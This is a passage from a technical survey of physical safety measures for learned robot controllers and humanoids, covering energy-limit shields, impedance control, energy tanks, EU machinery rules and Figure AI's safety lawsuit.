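3. Wherever the two could meet, it checks that the arm's kinetic energy would be below a limit for that body part and type of contact.
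4. If the whole motion passes, the arm carries out the step. If any part fails, the arm carries out the most recent braking motion that passed.

The test robot, a Schunk LWA 4P, repeated this cycle about 167 times a second. The arm starts from a standstill and takes a new step only when it has a verified way to stop afterwards, so it always has a safe motion available.

The energy limit depends on whether the arm could clamp the body part. The shield rules out clamping if the body part cannot touch both the arm and another surface (a wall, table or second robot link) at once, if the gap between the arm and that surface is wider than the body part, or if every point on the robot link is moving away from the surface. To account for two hands lying on top of each other, the shield combines body parts that could touch and adds up their thicknesses.

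For a hand and a blunt tool, the limit is 0.49 joules. This is close to the 0.52 joules that the contact model gives for a hand at its force limit. However, the shield applies its limit to all of the arm's energy, including energy that would only push the hand away. An arm with an effective mass of 12 kg could therefore touch a free hand at no more than about 0.29 m/s, compared with 1.35 m/s in the contact model. The limits are much lower for sharp tools, at 0.02 joules for an edged tool and a clamped hand.

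These limits have already been used to check a learned robot in a factory. In its safety analysis, *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports a calculated peak energy of 0.295 joules for the robot's motion near people, or 60% of the limit for a hand. Such an analysis covers only the motions included in it, whereas the shield checks each new motion before the arm makes it.

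### What the shield assumes

The most important assumption is that a sensor measures the person's pose with bounded error and delay. Thumm and colleagues used a motion-tracking system, though they say laser scanners or depth cameras could replace it. If the packing arm's policy mistook a hand for a box, the shield would still slow the arm, because it gets the hand's position from the tracking system rather than the policy. If the tracking system lost the hand, however, the shield would not account for it, and the arm could move at full speed.

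The shield also needs a map of everything that could trap a person. It assumes body parts are no thicker than those of 95% of people, unless someone tells the system about a larger user. It also assumes that no body part approaches faster than 1.6 m/s and that people do not actively move into a harmful contact. The last assumption is necessary because a 0.6 kg hand moving at 1.6 m/s carries about 0.77 joules, which exceeds the limit for a hand even if the robot is still.

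### The price of not knowing where people are

Thumm and colleagues compared the shield with other methods in simulation. They first recorded 30 trials in which people worked in the workspace of a stationary robot. Six people each did five tasks, such as stacking blocks, driving in screws and assembling a robot module, for three minutes per task. The researchers then simulated how far each method would have let the arm progress along a pick-and-place path during each trial. The table shows the progress of an arm with a blunt tool as a percentage of an unrestricted arm's progress.

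| Method | Information about people | Average progress | Counted as provably safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop zone: halt if anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | Distance from the base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Constant slow speed: never exceed 0.25 m/s | None | 38.5% | No |
| Dynamic stopping: halt at the last possible moment | Position of each body part | 59.2% | Yes |
| Slow zone: 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | Distance from the base | 64.5% | No |
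| Reflected mass: set speed by the mass felt in a collision | Position of each body part | 83.4% | No |
| SARA shield without the clamping check | Position of each body part | 82.3% | Yes |
| SARA shield | Position of each body part | 92.6% | Yes |

Only the constant slow speed uses no information about people. A job that takes an unrestricted arm one minute would take about 2.6 minutes at that speed, but only 1.08 minutes with the SARA shield. The difference is a rough measure of the time lost by not knowing where people are.

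The true loss in performance may be greater, because Thumm and colleagues do not count the constant slow speed as provably safe. Even a light robot can injure someone at 0.25 m/s if its tool is sharp, and a heavy one can exceed the force limits. The slow zone has the same problem. The reflected-mass method fails because it assumes the person is standing still.

A safe constant speed would have to satisfy the strictest energy limit at all times. At one point on its path, the test robot had an effective mass of 4.26 kg. At that mass, the 0.02 joule limit for an edged tool allows only about 0.1 m/s, and progress would probably fall to around 15%. For a blunt tool, the strictest limit is 0.11 joules, for the face, which allows about 0.23 m/s, so the 38.5% figure is nearly right in that case.

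Sensing people does not always make a robot more productive. The stop zone did far worse than the constant slow speed because people worked near the robot throughout each trial. It would reduce productivity much less in a workplace that people enter only occasionally. Dynamic stopping and the shield use the same information about body positions, so most of the gap between 59.2% and 92.6% comes from allowing gentle contact.

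The comparison also favored both zones by leaving out the arm's reach. The stop zone's 1.17 m comes from an example by Svarny and colleagues, who used a longer stopping time of 0.43 seconds. When they measured from the robot's base, they added the arm's reach of 0.8 m, since the gripper may be much closer to the person than the base is. Thumm and colleagues measured both the 1.17 m and the slow zone's 0.73 m from the base without adding the reach. Larger zones would have slowed the robot even more. It is also doubtful that a stop zone this small should count as provably safe.

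The benefit of the clamping check is hard to interpret. Removing the check lowers progress with a blunt tool from 92.6% to 82.3%, but the listed energy limits for blunt tools are the same whether or not the body part is clamped, so by those limits the check should make no difference. A benefit of this size is easier to believe for sharp tools, because their limits differ widely between the two cases.

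Thumm and colleagues then ran the shield on the real robot while a person did the same tasks beside it. With the shield, the robot made 93.7% as much progress as a simulated unrestricted arm, compared with 55.9% with dynamic stopping. These results are close to those of the simulation, which suggests that people's awareness of a moving robot did not change the outcome much.

### Force and pendulum tests

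To test clamped contacts, Thumm and colleagues drove the arm into a device that measures collision force. They tested four tool shapes with settings for five body parts, measuring each combination five times, and none of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. ISO has no force limits for sharp tools, so they calculated limits for those tools from the energy limits. The shield does not control lasting squeezes, so a separate force sensor on the arm triggered a reaction within 100 milliseconds to prevent them.

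In the tests, the person's position was entered by hand, so the shield's calculations placed a body part exactly where the measuring device stood. The tests therefore support the claim that the arm stays within its limits when the position is right, but they don't show whether the system would have detected a person.

For free contacts, the arm struck a pendulum weighing between 1.1 and 6.1 kg, with the shield's energy limit set between 0.1 and 0.7 joules. The energy the pendulum received, measured by the height of its swing, was always below the limit. This is weaker evidence about the arm's own energy, because the arm passes on all of its energy only if the masses match and none is lost in the collision. At higher speeds the readings were far below the limit, and Thumm and colleagues suspect that the impact was less elastic than they had assumed.

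### Replacing motion tracking with cameras

Few workplaces have a motion-tracking system. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with cameras and learned models that estimate a person's pose and predict their next movements. This version allows no contact with a moving arm, and learned perception is now part of the safeguard.

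To allow for errors, the system draws a sphere around the predicted position of each joint. The researchers set the size of the spheres with a method called conformal prediction. They compared predictions with recorded movements not used in training, then enlarged the spheres until they contained the true position 99.99% of the time. This guarantee holds for new movements only if they resemble the recorded ones. A monitor therefore checks for unfamiliar input, and when it finds any, the system uses its earlier predictions instead.

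The spheres' median volume was 7.6 times smaller than that of sets based on the standard assumption that people may move at up to 2 m/s in any direction. On the test data, the spheres missed the true position 0.016% of the time, slightly more than the intended 0.01%. Most misses are harmless because the robot is somewhere else. To estimate how many would be dangerous, the researchers replayed the failed predictions at 265 billion random positions around a simulated robot and found four dangerous failures. From this they calculated, with 99.999% confidence, that there would be at most 0.95 dangerous failures per million hours, just inside the range for performance level d.

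That number depends heavily on the test conditions. All the test movements came from one person, and the researchers removed any faster than 2 m/s. They also assumed that the person spends only 2.3 minutes of each hour in the robot's workspace. In the SARA trials, people were there all the time. If the risk grows in proportion to time spent in the workspace, the bound for such work would be about 25 dangerous failures per million hours.

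Thumm and colleagues say their result is necessary but not sufficient for level d. The system has a single channel with no backup hardware, so it cannot meet category 3 on its own. The guarantee also assumes that exactly one person is present, and it no longer applies once a second worker comes to the table.

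## Learned robot controllers with limits on motion, force and energy

A safeguard that relies on cameras to detect people fails when it misses someone. Limits that use only measurements of the robot itself, such as joint angles and the force at the wrist, avoid this problem. Designers can apply these limits to the commands that a learned policy sends to the motors.

Many current policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that sits between such a policy and the motors and computes the motor commands. The controller usually runs much faster than the policy. In *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the policy issues a short sequence of movements about three times a second, while the controller updates 1,000 times a second, so the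 controller can react to a contact that began after the policy last received an image.

### Clipping and projection

The simplest limit is clipping, which replaces any number outside a fixed range with the nearest number inside it. In *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to guide a robot arm through a maze by touch, without a camera. Each action can shift the arm's target position by at most 3 cm along each of two axes.

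Clipping each number separately can change the direction of a movement. If a policy asks for 10 cm forward and 2 cm to the left, and the forward motion is clipped to 3 cm, the arm's path turns from 11 degrees left of straight ahead to 34 degrees. Scaling both numbers by the same factor would give 3 cm and 0.6 cm and keep the direction. More generally, a controller can project a command by replacing it with the nearest command that satisfies all the limits at once. The limits can include virtual walls around the workspace, because the controller can calculate the tool's position from the joint angles.

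A controller can also clip movements according to force. *Contact Harness* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to control robot arms. Its controller divides each movement into small increments and checks the force before each one. If the force along an axis is above a soft limit, the controller drops any part of the increment that would press harder along that axis, but the arm can still slide sideways or back away.

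However, GPT-6 Astra can adjust the soft limit, for example by raising it when a plug needs a firm push. If the model mistook a finger for a socket, it might raise the limit just before pushing. To guard against such a mistake, the limit needs a ceiling that the model cannot change.

### Limits on sudden changes

A rate limit caps how much a command may change from one control step to the next. Suppose a policy misreads an image and sends a stationary arm towards the wrong side of the table. If the controller limits acceleration to 1 m/s², the arm moves only 5 mm in the first tenth of a second, so a correct reading of the next image may arrive in time. But the same limit would delay a necessary stop, so designers should exempt braking from it.

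A command can also become unsafe as it ages. The controller in *PaCo-VLA* (Cao, Li and You, 2026) discards a policy's proposal after 0.3 seconds and a force reading after 0.05 seconds. When it has no valid proposal, it reduces the arm's stiffness and pauses the task.

### Making the arm behave like a spring

An ordinary position controller pushes harder as long as something keeps the arm from its target, until the motors reach their limits. Impedance control makes the arm behave as if a spring connected it to the target. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066*, describe the controller's force as that of a virtual spring and damper:

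F = K(x_target − x) − Dv

Here K is the stiffness, x the arm's position, D the damping and v the speed. When something blocks the arm, v is zero and only the spring force remains. The maze policy can choose a stiffness between 300 and 1,000 N/m. With a position error of 3 cm, the arm pushes with 9 to 30 N along one axis, or up to 42 N diagonally, whatever it is touching.

This bound holds only if the controller measures each new target from the arm's actual position. If it measures from the previous target instead, the target moves farther from a blocked arm with each step. Ten steps of 3 cm would put the target 30 cm away, and the force could reach 300 N.

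The spring also does little to soften the first impact, which depends mainly on the arm's speed and mass. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose using the controller to lower the arm's effective mass, so that the contact formula in ISO/TS 15066 permits a higher speed. But the first peak in force may come before the controller can react. Their results come from simulation, so relying on the higher speed without measuring real impacts would be unwise.

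Choosing the stiffness is difficult. When a robot in *OmniVIC* (2025) tried to close a drawer, constant high stiffness caused excessive force, while constant low stiffness could not overcome friction. Zhang, Huang and colleagues let a vision-language model choose the stiffness from images, the instruction and force readings. When the force is too high, the fast controller can reduce the chosen stiffness to as little as a fifth of its value. A model that mistakes a hand for a stuck drawer may choose the highest stiffness permitted, so a designer should use that stiffness to calculate the worst push.

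### Contact forces with and without the limits

The table shows results from simulated tests in 2026. In the rows from Cao and colleagues, the last two columns give the share of runs that stayed within limits on force and torque and met a condition on energy.

| Policy | Limit | Success without limit | Success with limit | Force result without limit | Force result with limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
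| GPT-6 Astra (Shan and colleagues) | Impedance control and soft force limit | 62.5% | 95.0% | Peak of 28.6 N | Peak of 9.7 N |
| Three vision-language-action models (Zhang, Huang and colleagues) | Adjustable stiffness | 9.86% | 17.29% | Included in success | Included in success |
| OpenVLA (Cao and colleagues) | Projection | 0% | 0.75% | 73.1% within limits | 82.7% within limits |
| π0.5 (Cao and colleagues) | Projection | 26.4% | 26.4% | 87.5% within limits | 95.8% within limits |
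| Octo (Cao and colleagues) | Projection | 0% | 0% | 100% within limits | 100% within limits |

The limit did not lower the success rate in any of these comparisons. Shan and colleagues tested inserting a peg, wiping, writing and pivoting a box, with ten runs of each. The arm inserted the peg eight times with the limits and never without them. A stiff arm jams easily, so some of this improvement is probably real. But a run also counted as a failure if a force above 50 N lasted for 0.2 seconds, which favours the gentler controller. The researchers removed both limits together, so the results don't show how much each one contributed.

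The peak forces in that test include only those that lasted at least 0.2 seconds, so they show how hard the arm squeezes but leave out brief impacts. On a real arm with the limits on, GPT-6 Astra fully inserted 136 of 150 connectors, with a median peak force of 20 N. This force is low for a blunt contact, but a narrow edge pressing that hard on a hand could reach the pressure limit.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues stopped a run and counted it as a failure after three consecutive force readings above 30 N. Even with adjustable stiffness, the average success rate was only 17.29%. A force limit can make a policy gentler, but a policy that needs large forces to finish its task will often fail under that limit.

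The Octo policy never broke a limit, but it also never completed the task, so the share of safe runs means little without the success rate. The result for π0.5 is more informative. Projection cut the runs that broke a limit from 18 to 6 out of 144 without changing the success rate.

Cao and colleagues also gave their own system false information. When they masked its camera images, it failed all 144 runs but stayed within the limits in every one, as it should if the limits don't depend on perception. The same happened when they named the wrong object. But when they replaced the policy's proposals with random ones, only 79.2% of runs stayed within the limits. The same protective layer was on throughout, so its success still depended partly on what the policy proposed. They did not run this test without the layer, so it is also unclear how much of the good result with masked images was due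 to the layer.

A policy may also use as much force as a limit allows. In *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (2026), the policy receives the force limit as an input. As the limit rises, the policy finishes sooner and its peak force increases. Designers should therefore expect forces close to the limit, even if the policy used little force under a lower one.

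### Energy tanks

Adjustable stiffness is also a problem because raising it can add energy. A spring of stiffness K stretched by a distance x stores ½Kx² of energy. If a policy raises the stiffness from 300 to 1,000 N/m while the spring is stretched by 3 cm, it adds about 0.32 joules, which the motors can pass on to whatever the arm is touching. Repeated changes can make the arm shake against a surface with growing force.

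Engineers call a robot passive if it can never give its surroundings more energy than it started with plus what they put into it. An energy tank is a software account that enforces this. Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*, describe a basic version:

1. The designer fills the tank with E joules at the start of a task.
2. In each control step, the controller multiplies the torque of each motor by the angle through which its joint has moved. The sum is the work done by the motors.
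3. The controller subtracts this work from the tank.
4. When the tank is almost empty, the controller sets the policy's torques to zero.

In symbols, the energy left after a step is

Eₖ₊₁ = Eₖ − Σ τᵢΔqᵢ,

where τᵢ is the torque of motor i and Δqᵢ is the movement of its joint. The calculation is exact if the torque stays constant during the step and each position sensor sits at its motor. It uses no information about the surroundings. It counts all the work the motors do, including the work of accelerating the arm and overcoming friction in its joints, so only part of the energy reaches anything outside the robot.

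### A forearm mistaken for a table top

Suppose a worker rests a forearm on a bench that a robot is wiping. The policy mistakes the forearm for a raised part of the bench, presses a cloth against it with 20 N and starts to wipe. If friction is half the pressing force, the robot has to overcome 10 N, so a 30 cm stroke takes 3 joules. Ignoring losses in the joints, a 6-joule energy tank (the size Zhang, Solak and colleagues used in their deployment tests) is empty after two strokes. The wiping then stops, even though the policy still mistakes the forearm for part of the bench.

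The same tank gives poor protection against a hard push. In the ISO/TS 15066 contact model, a forearm has a stiffness of 40 N/mm, so 6 joules are enough to press on it with about 690 N, more than four times the limit for a clamped forearm. A tank that kept the force within that limit could hold only 0.32 joules, enough to wipe about 3 cm.

The tank also doesn't limit how long a force lasts. Once the cloth stops moving, the motors do no work, so the arm can press on the forearm indefinitely without using energy from the tank. The tank's energy accounting also doesn't depend on the shape of the tool. If the robot were holding a scraper, its edge could cut the skin with very little energy. The SARA shield allows only 0.02 joules for an edged tool and a clamped hand.

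A load can add energy that is not included in the tank's energy budget. A 5 kg box that falls 1 m lands with about 49 joules of kinetic energy, even if the motors do no work as it falls. If the controller cuts all motor torque when the tank is empty, it may cause such a fall. The controller therefore has to keep supporting the arm and its load against gravity even when the tank is empty, and the gripper has to stay closed.

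The arm may also still be moving when the tank runs out, so something must then brake it. If all 6 joules had gone into the motion of an arm with an effective mass of 12 kg, it would be moving at 1 m/s.

### What refills the tank

In the basic version, the tank gains energy when the motors brake the arm or a person pushes it back against them. Zanella, Palli and colleagues warn that refilling weakens the link between the tank and safety. Starting with a very large amount of energy is just as bad, because the robot remains formally passive but the tank has no effect until it is nearly empty. They suggest estimating the energy the task needs and filling the tank with little more than that. An empty tank would then also be a sign that something had gone wrong.

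*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi, 2023) sets the size of the controller's energy tank from the limits on contact with the human body. In free motion, the arm's kinetic energy then cannot exceed the limit for the chosen body part. That limit depends on which body part is nearest to the robot, so the robot has to identify it. Without perception, the controller would have to use the strictest limit all the time.

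Their tank also recovers energy that the arm loses in a collision, so the robot can continue its task. By their equations, a slow push against a forearm hardly drains the tank, because the energy that goes into the forearm is added back to it. The tank still bounds the energy of the arm's motion but no longer bounds the total work done on the person.

Other systems use "tank" for quite different ways of accounting for energy. *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) uses a tank that only drains.

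| System | What drains the tank | What refills it | What happens when it is empty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zanella, Palli and colleagues | Work done by the motors | Braking, or pushes against the motors | The policy's torques drop to zero |
| Benzi and colleagues | Work done by the controller's force | Braking and energy lost in collisions | The controller reduces the force, if necessary to zero |
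| Huang and colleagues | Commanded force times speed | Nothing | The command shrinks to zero |
| Zhang, Solak and colleagues | Work done by the virtual spring | Energy flowing back into the spring | The stiffness stops rising, but the arm keeps working |
| Cao and colleagues | Increases in stiffness and virtual mass | Energy lost to damping | Stiffness and virtual mass stop rising |

The last two systems prevent a changing spring from adding unlimited energy, but they don't stop the arm after a fixed amount of work. In the wiping example, a robot with either of them could go on rubbing the forearm. Cao and colleagues say that passivity does not limit peak force. In one set of 192 simulated runs, their system never violated the passivity condition but exceeded a force or torque limit in about nine.

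Some designers also limit power, the rate at which energy leaves the tank. This helps with sudden, fast pushes but not with slow ones, because power is force multiplied by speed. A limit of 0.5 W still permits a force of 50 N at 1 cm/s.

Huang and colleagues tested two policies on a real arm in a maze, both with a tank and a power limit. The policy that planned a whole path reached the goal in 89% of runs, compared with 60% for the one that chose each step separately. Its near-peak force was also lower (8.5 N versus 11.2 N). But the two policies still exceeded the power limit 2.3% and 3.1% of the time. A likely reason is that the tank calculates power from the commanded force, while the measurements used the actual force at the wrist.

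### Training with the limit, and taking it away

Zhang, Solak and colleagues compared adding energy limits after training with teaching the policy about them. Their ordinary policy got through the simulated maze every time when they ignored its energy use. When they counted any breach of a 6 joule energy budget or a 0.5 watt limit on energy flow as a failure, it did worst because it kept exceeding the flow limit. After they added a layer that enforced both limits, it got through the maze again. So a designer can sometimes add a limit to a finished policy and still have it do its task.

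Policies penalised in training for breaking energy limits used less energy but learned more slowly. One that had to respect both an energy budget and a limit on energy flow succeeded in only 62% of tests on average, with large differences between training runs. In three attempts each on the real arm, the energy-aware policies succeeded every time, while the ordinary policy failed once by pressing too hard at a turn. Three attempts are too few to show a difference, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the layer was working during the failure.

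One approach leaves the enforcing layer off during training because it would correct unsafe actions before the policy experienced the consequences. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) argues that a policy should instead train on the system it will run on, including the filter that corrects its actions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, training with the filter need not reduce final performance if the same filter stays on in use. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the policy learns to avoid actions that the filter would override.

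Zhang, Solak and colleagues want a policy that uses little energy by itself, whereas the goal in the other three papers is for the policy and the filter to work well together. The filters in those papers may also need more information about the surroundings than an energy tank does. But both approaches keep the limit active after training.

A policy trained behind a limit may depend on it. If the controller clips every movement to 3 cm, a policy that commands 10 cm gets the same result as one that commands 3 cm, so training does not favor the smaller command. If someone later removes the clip, the first policy will move the arm 10 cm. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) states more generally that the guarantee covers the corrected actions, not the policy itself. Zhang, Solak and colleagues likewise found that even their energy-aware policies needed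 the layer for a guarantee.

A policy can do better if it is trained to reproduce the filter's corrections. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) tested each such policy in 100 simulated runs with the filter removed. Among the policies that steered by acceleration, only two variants collided in the scenes used for training, and both had learned the corrections poorly. This is encouraging for familiar scenes, but is evidence only about average behaviour.

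### The EU Machinery Regulation

Regulation 2023/1230 will replace a 2006 directive and apply to new machinery in the European Union from 20 January 2027. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) notes that changes to the timetable of the EU's AI Act do not postpone this date. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) identifies the regulation's treatment of robot autonomy and "self-evolving behaviour" as a central new feature.

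Section 1.2.1 of the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III covers control systems with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Such a system must not make the machine perform "actions beyond its defined task and movement space". It must also be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it inherently safe.

A controller can use joint sensors to keep the arm inside a defined movement space, even when the policy misperceives the scene. The defined task is harder to enforce, because a robot that wipes a person's forearm instead of the bench is still inside its movement space, and its joints move much as they would if it were wiping the bench. A manufacturer could define the task partly in physical terms, such as wiping with a soft cloth at no more than 20 N. The controller could then enforce the force limit,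 but it still could not detect whether the cloth was on the bench or on a person.

It is also unclear which robots the requirement covers. Many learned policies stop learning before they reach a customer, so on a narrow reading their behaviour does not evolve. Intertek, a testing company that sells compliance services, argues that a model with fixed parameters may still count if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. That interpretation is not binding, but it would probably include most vision-language-action models.

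Annex I of the Regulation separately requires an outside body to assess machine-learning systems that have self-evolving behaviour and ensure safety functions. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep the learned policy out of the safety functions and to enforce limits on speed, force and position with conventional controls. The research controllers described above would have to qualify as safety functions before manufacturers could use them to enforce these limits.

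## Humanoid robots, which can fall when they stop

Engineers developed force limits and energy tanks mainly for arms on a fixed base. When such an arm reaches a limit, it can cut the power to its motors and let its brakes hold it still. A two-legged humanoid stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. If it cuts the power, it falls, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect.

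### Why the legs have to be fast and strong

A walking robot is roughly an upside-down pendulum. Its body tips over the standing foot, and it catches itself by putting the other foot in front. In the simplest model of walking, which keeps the body at a constant height and ignores the mass of the legs, a robot moving at speed v comes to rest above its foot if the foot lands a distance

d = v√(h/g)

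ahead of its centre of mass. Here h is the height of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a robot with its centre of mass 0.9 m up and a speed of 0.5 m/s, d is about 15 cm. If somebody bumps into the robot and doubles its speed, the distance doubles too.

The foot also has to get there in time. Swinging a foot half a metre forward in 0.3 seconds takes an average speed of 1.7 m/s, nearly seven times the "reduced speed" of 250 mm/s for robot arms. A robot whose legs were limited to that reduced speed would fall over if shoved hard.

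Force caps have a similar problem. A 70 kg robot standing on one leg presses on the floor with about 690 N from its weight alone, while ISO/TS 15066 allows 140 N on a clamped hand. If the robot stepped on somebody's hand, no motor setting could bring the force within the limit. An energy tank would not work either, because walking uses energy all the time and would eventually empty it. Setting the policy's torques to zero at that point would make the robot collapse.

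The arms are easier to limit, since the robot doesn't stand on them. Balance also limits how hard a humanoid can steadily push a person. If its heels are 12 cm behind its centre of mass and it pushes at a height of 1.3 m, it starts to tip backwards at about 63 N, unless it leans in or braces itself. This limit doesn't protect against a fast blow, which is over before the robot tips, or against a squeeze between its two hands.

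### Stopping without falling

Agility Robotics makes a humanoid called Digit that carries bins in warehouses and factories. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the emergency stop on an earlier version performs a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop gently without falling over. A category 0 stop would cut the power at once.

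A category 1 stop works only if the joint sensors, the balance software and the motors keep working for a moment after somebody presses the button. If one of them has failed, the robot may fall anyway. The stop doesn't depend on the robot's cameras, but it depends on many more parts than a fixed arm's brakes do.

A humanoid may be able to freeze when both feet are on the ground, but in mid-stride it has to finish its step. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, warns that stopping a physical action midway can create new risks. The article recommends withdrawing a robot's authorization at random points and checking its response against an approved exit plan. A tester could apply this to a humanoid by pressing the stop button at random points in its stride, with and without a load.

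### The energy of a walk and of a fall

A 70 kg robot walking at 0.5 m/s has a kinetic energy of ½ × 70 × 0.5², or about 9 joules. If it falls from standing and its centre of mass drops 0.9 m, gravity supplies 70 × 9.81 × 0.9, or about 620 joules, about 70 times as much. The table compares these energies with two limits from the SARA shield, which checks a robot arm's motions before they happen.

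| Situation | Energy (J) |
| --- | --- |
| Limit for an arm with a blunt tool touching a face | 0.11 |
| Limit for an arm with a blunt tool touching a hand | 0.49 |
| 70 kg robot walking at 0.5 m/s | 9 |
| Same robot, toppling, 30 degrees from vertical | 83 |
| Same robot, complete fall | 620 |

The robot would hit a person standing nearby before it reached the floor, so they would not receive all 620 joules. Suppose it topples stiffly, like a uniform rod 1.8 m tall. When it has tilted 30 degrees, its head is moving at about 2.7 m/s and would hit somebody standing 0.9 m away at roughly face height. The robot takes about 0.9 seconds to fall that far from a lean of 5 degrees, which leaves little time to step aside. Later in the fall, when its head is moving faster, it could hit a small child or somebody kneeling. The head would reach the floor at about 7.3 m/s.

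A robot without power would more likely fold at the knees and hips than topple stiffly. It would then land closer to its feet, but the fall would release about the same energy. A person it hit would absorb only part of that energy, but even 1% of 620 joules is more than twelve times the limit for a hand.

If the motors stay on, the robot can safely get rid of most of this energy by sitting down. This lowers its centre of mass from 0.9 to 0.3 m and leaves about 200 joules for any later fall. Sitting or crouching is therefore a better safe state for a humanoid than standing still, provided that nobody is underneath.

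### The lawsuit against Figure AI

A humanoid can also injure people with its arms. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the Californian robot maker Figure AI, makes unusually specific allegations about this in a lawsuit against the company. He filed it in the US District Court for the Northern District of California on 21 November 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025).

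Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the complaint. Gruendel alleges that he ran impact tests in July 2025 in which the robot moved at "super-human speed" and produced a force "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". He calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary of the case, identifies the robot as the company's Figure 02 model.

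Gruendel also describes an incident in which a robot malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee standing next to it. He says the blow left a gash a quarter of an inch (about 6 mm) deep in the stainless-steel door. He alleges that Figure had no system for tracking such near misses, that it largely abandoned work on an emergency stop button, and that it removed a safety feature because somebody disliked how it looked. According to DDG's summary, Figure dismissed him on 2 September 2025, a few days after his most detailed written warnings, citing a "change in direction".

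A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his claims were "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". As of early December 2026, no trial had tested any of the claims, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026).

The force allegation is hard to assess without a figure in newtons, because pain thresholds differ widely across the body. Under the Fraunhofer pain limits for brief contact, twenty times the threshold would be 1,400 N on the face and up to 7,800 N on the hand. A trial might not establish how hard the robot hits either. One of the California laws Gruendel relies on protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation, so a court could decide whether Figure retaliated against him without ruling on the force.

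If the refrigerator incident happened as he describes it, an emergency stop button would probably not have prevented it, because a punch is over before anyone can react. A separate safety function that capped the arm's speed could have weakened the blow, whatever caused the malfunction.

### Digit 5

Agility's earlier Digit models had to work behind physical barriers. In September 2026 the company unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without such barriers. Digit 5 is nearly six feet tall and weighs 284 pounds (129 kg), about twice as much as the earlier Digit (Koetsier, 2026, *Agility Launches Digit 5*). It can lift 50 pounds, and early customers will get it in mid-2027.

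*Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, describes a robot that uses AI algorithms and new sensors to recognise when people are near, so that it can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. The robot also gives visual and audible warnings before it moves. Koetsier adds that it can take evasive action and has an independent safety controller.

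As Agility describes it, the robot's safety response depends on first recognising a person. In an interview in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, the company's representative imagines meeting a humanoid in an aisle. The robot has to recognise that "I'm a human, not a stone pillar", and then power off parts of itself. If Digit 5 mistook a person for a pillar, it would presumably still steer around them, but it might pass too closely or too fast, and it would not allow for the person stepping sideways.

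The separate controller helps with only some errors. If it monitors the robot's speed or balance through joint sensors, that protection still works when the robot overlooks a person. But if it triggers a stop only after the AI reports a person, it will miss everyone the AI misses, however reliable its own electronics are. Neither Koetsier nor Claims Journal explains which signals the controller uses.

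Agility has also added protection from outside the robot. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a partnership with FORT Robotics, which supplies a pendant for stopping a robot by hand and systems that give the robot information from beyond its own sensors. For example, a fixed scanner at the end of an aisle could alert the robot to a person its cameras had missed. The pendant works regardless of what the robot perceives, but only if the person holding it notices the danger in time.

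Neither account of the launch names a certificate or a performance level for Digit 5. In a 2025 press release about the earlier Digit, Agility Robotics called compliance with "multiple standards" a step towards humanoids that can safely work with people. That compliance may cover functions such as the emergency stop, but it doesn't show that Digit 5 can reliably detect a person.

The company also points to more than 65,000 hours of operation at customers' sites. The robots worked behind barriers for those hours, so that record provides little evidence about encounters with people. The hours are also too few to show that the robots meet performance level d, which allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. Even if the robots had worked among people all that time without a dangerous failure, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that such failures happen less than about 46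 times per million hours.

### Standards for humanoids

In 2025 ISO began work on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning they need a working controller to stay upright. According to heise online, Agility and Figure are helping to develop standards for collaborative humanoids. Since ISO 25785-1 is for industrial robots, a humanoid in a home would need other rules.

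*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that work on safety standards lags behind the technology. Recent research on physical safety focuses mostly on using perception to avoid collisions, and on flexible mechanisms and control methods that cope with hardware faults and falls.

China has moved faster. Its market regulator approved six national standards for humanoids in 2026, effective 1 April 2027. According to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026), they cover general rules, perception, decision-making, motion control, task operation and simulated testing. Gasgoo describes the perception standard as recommended rather than mandatory.

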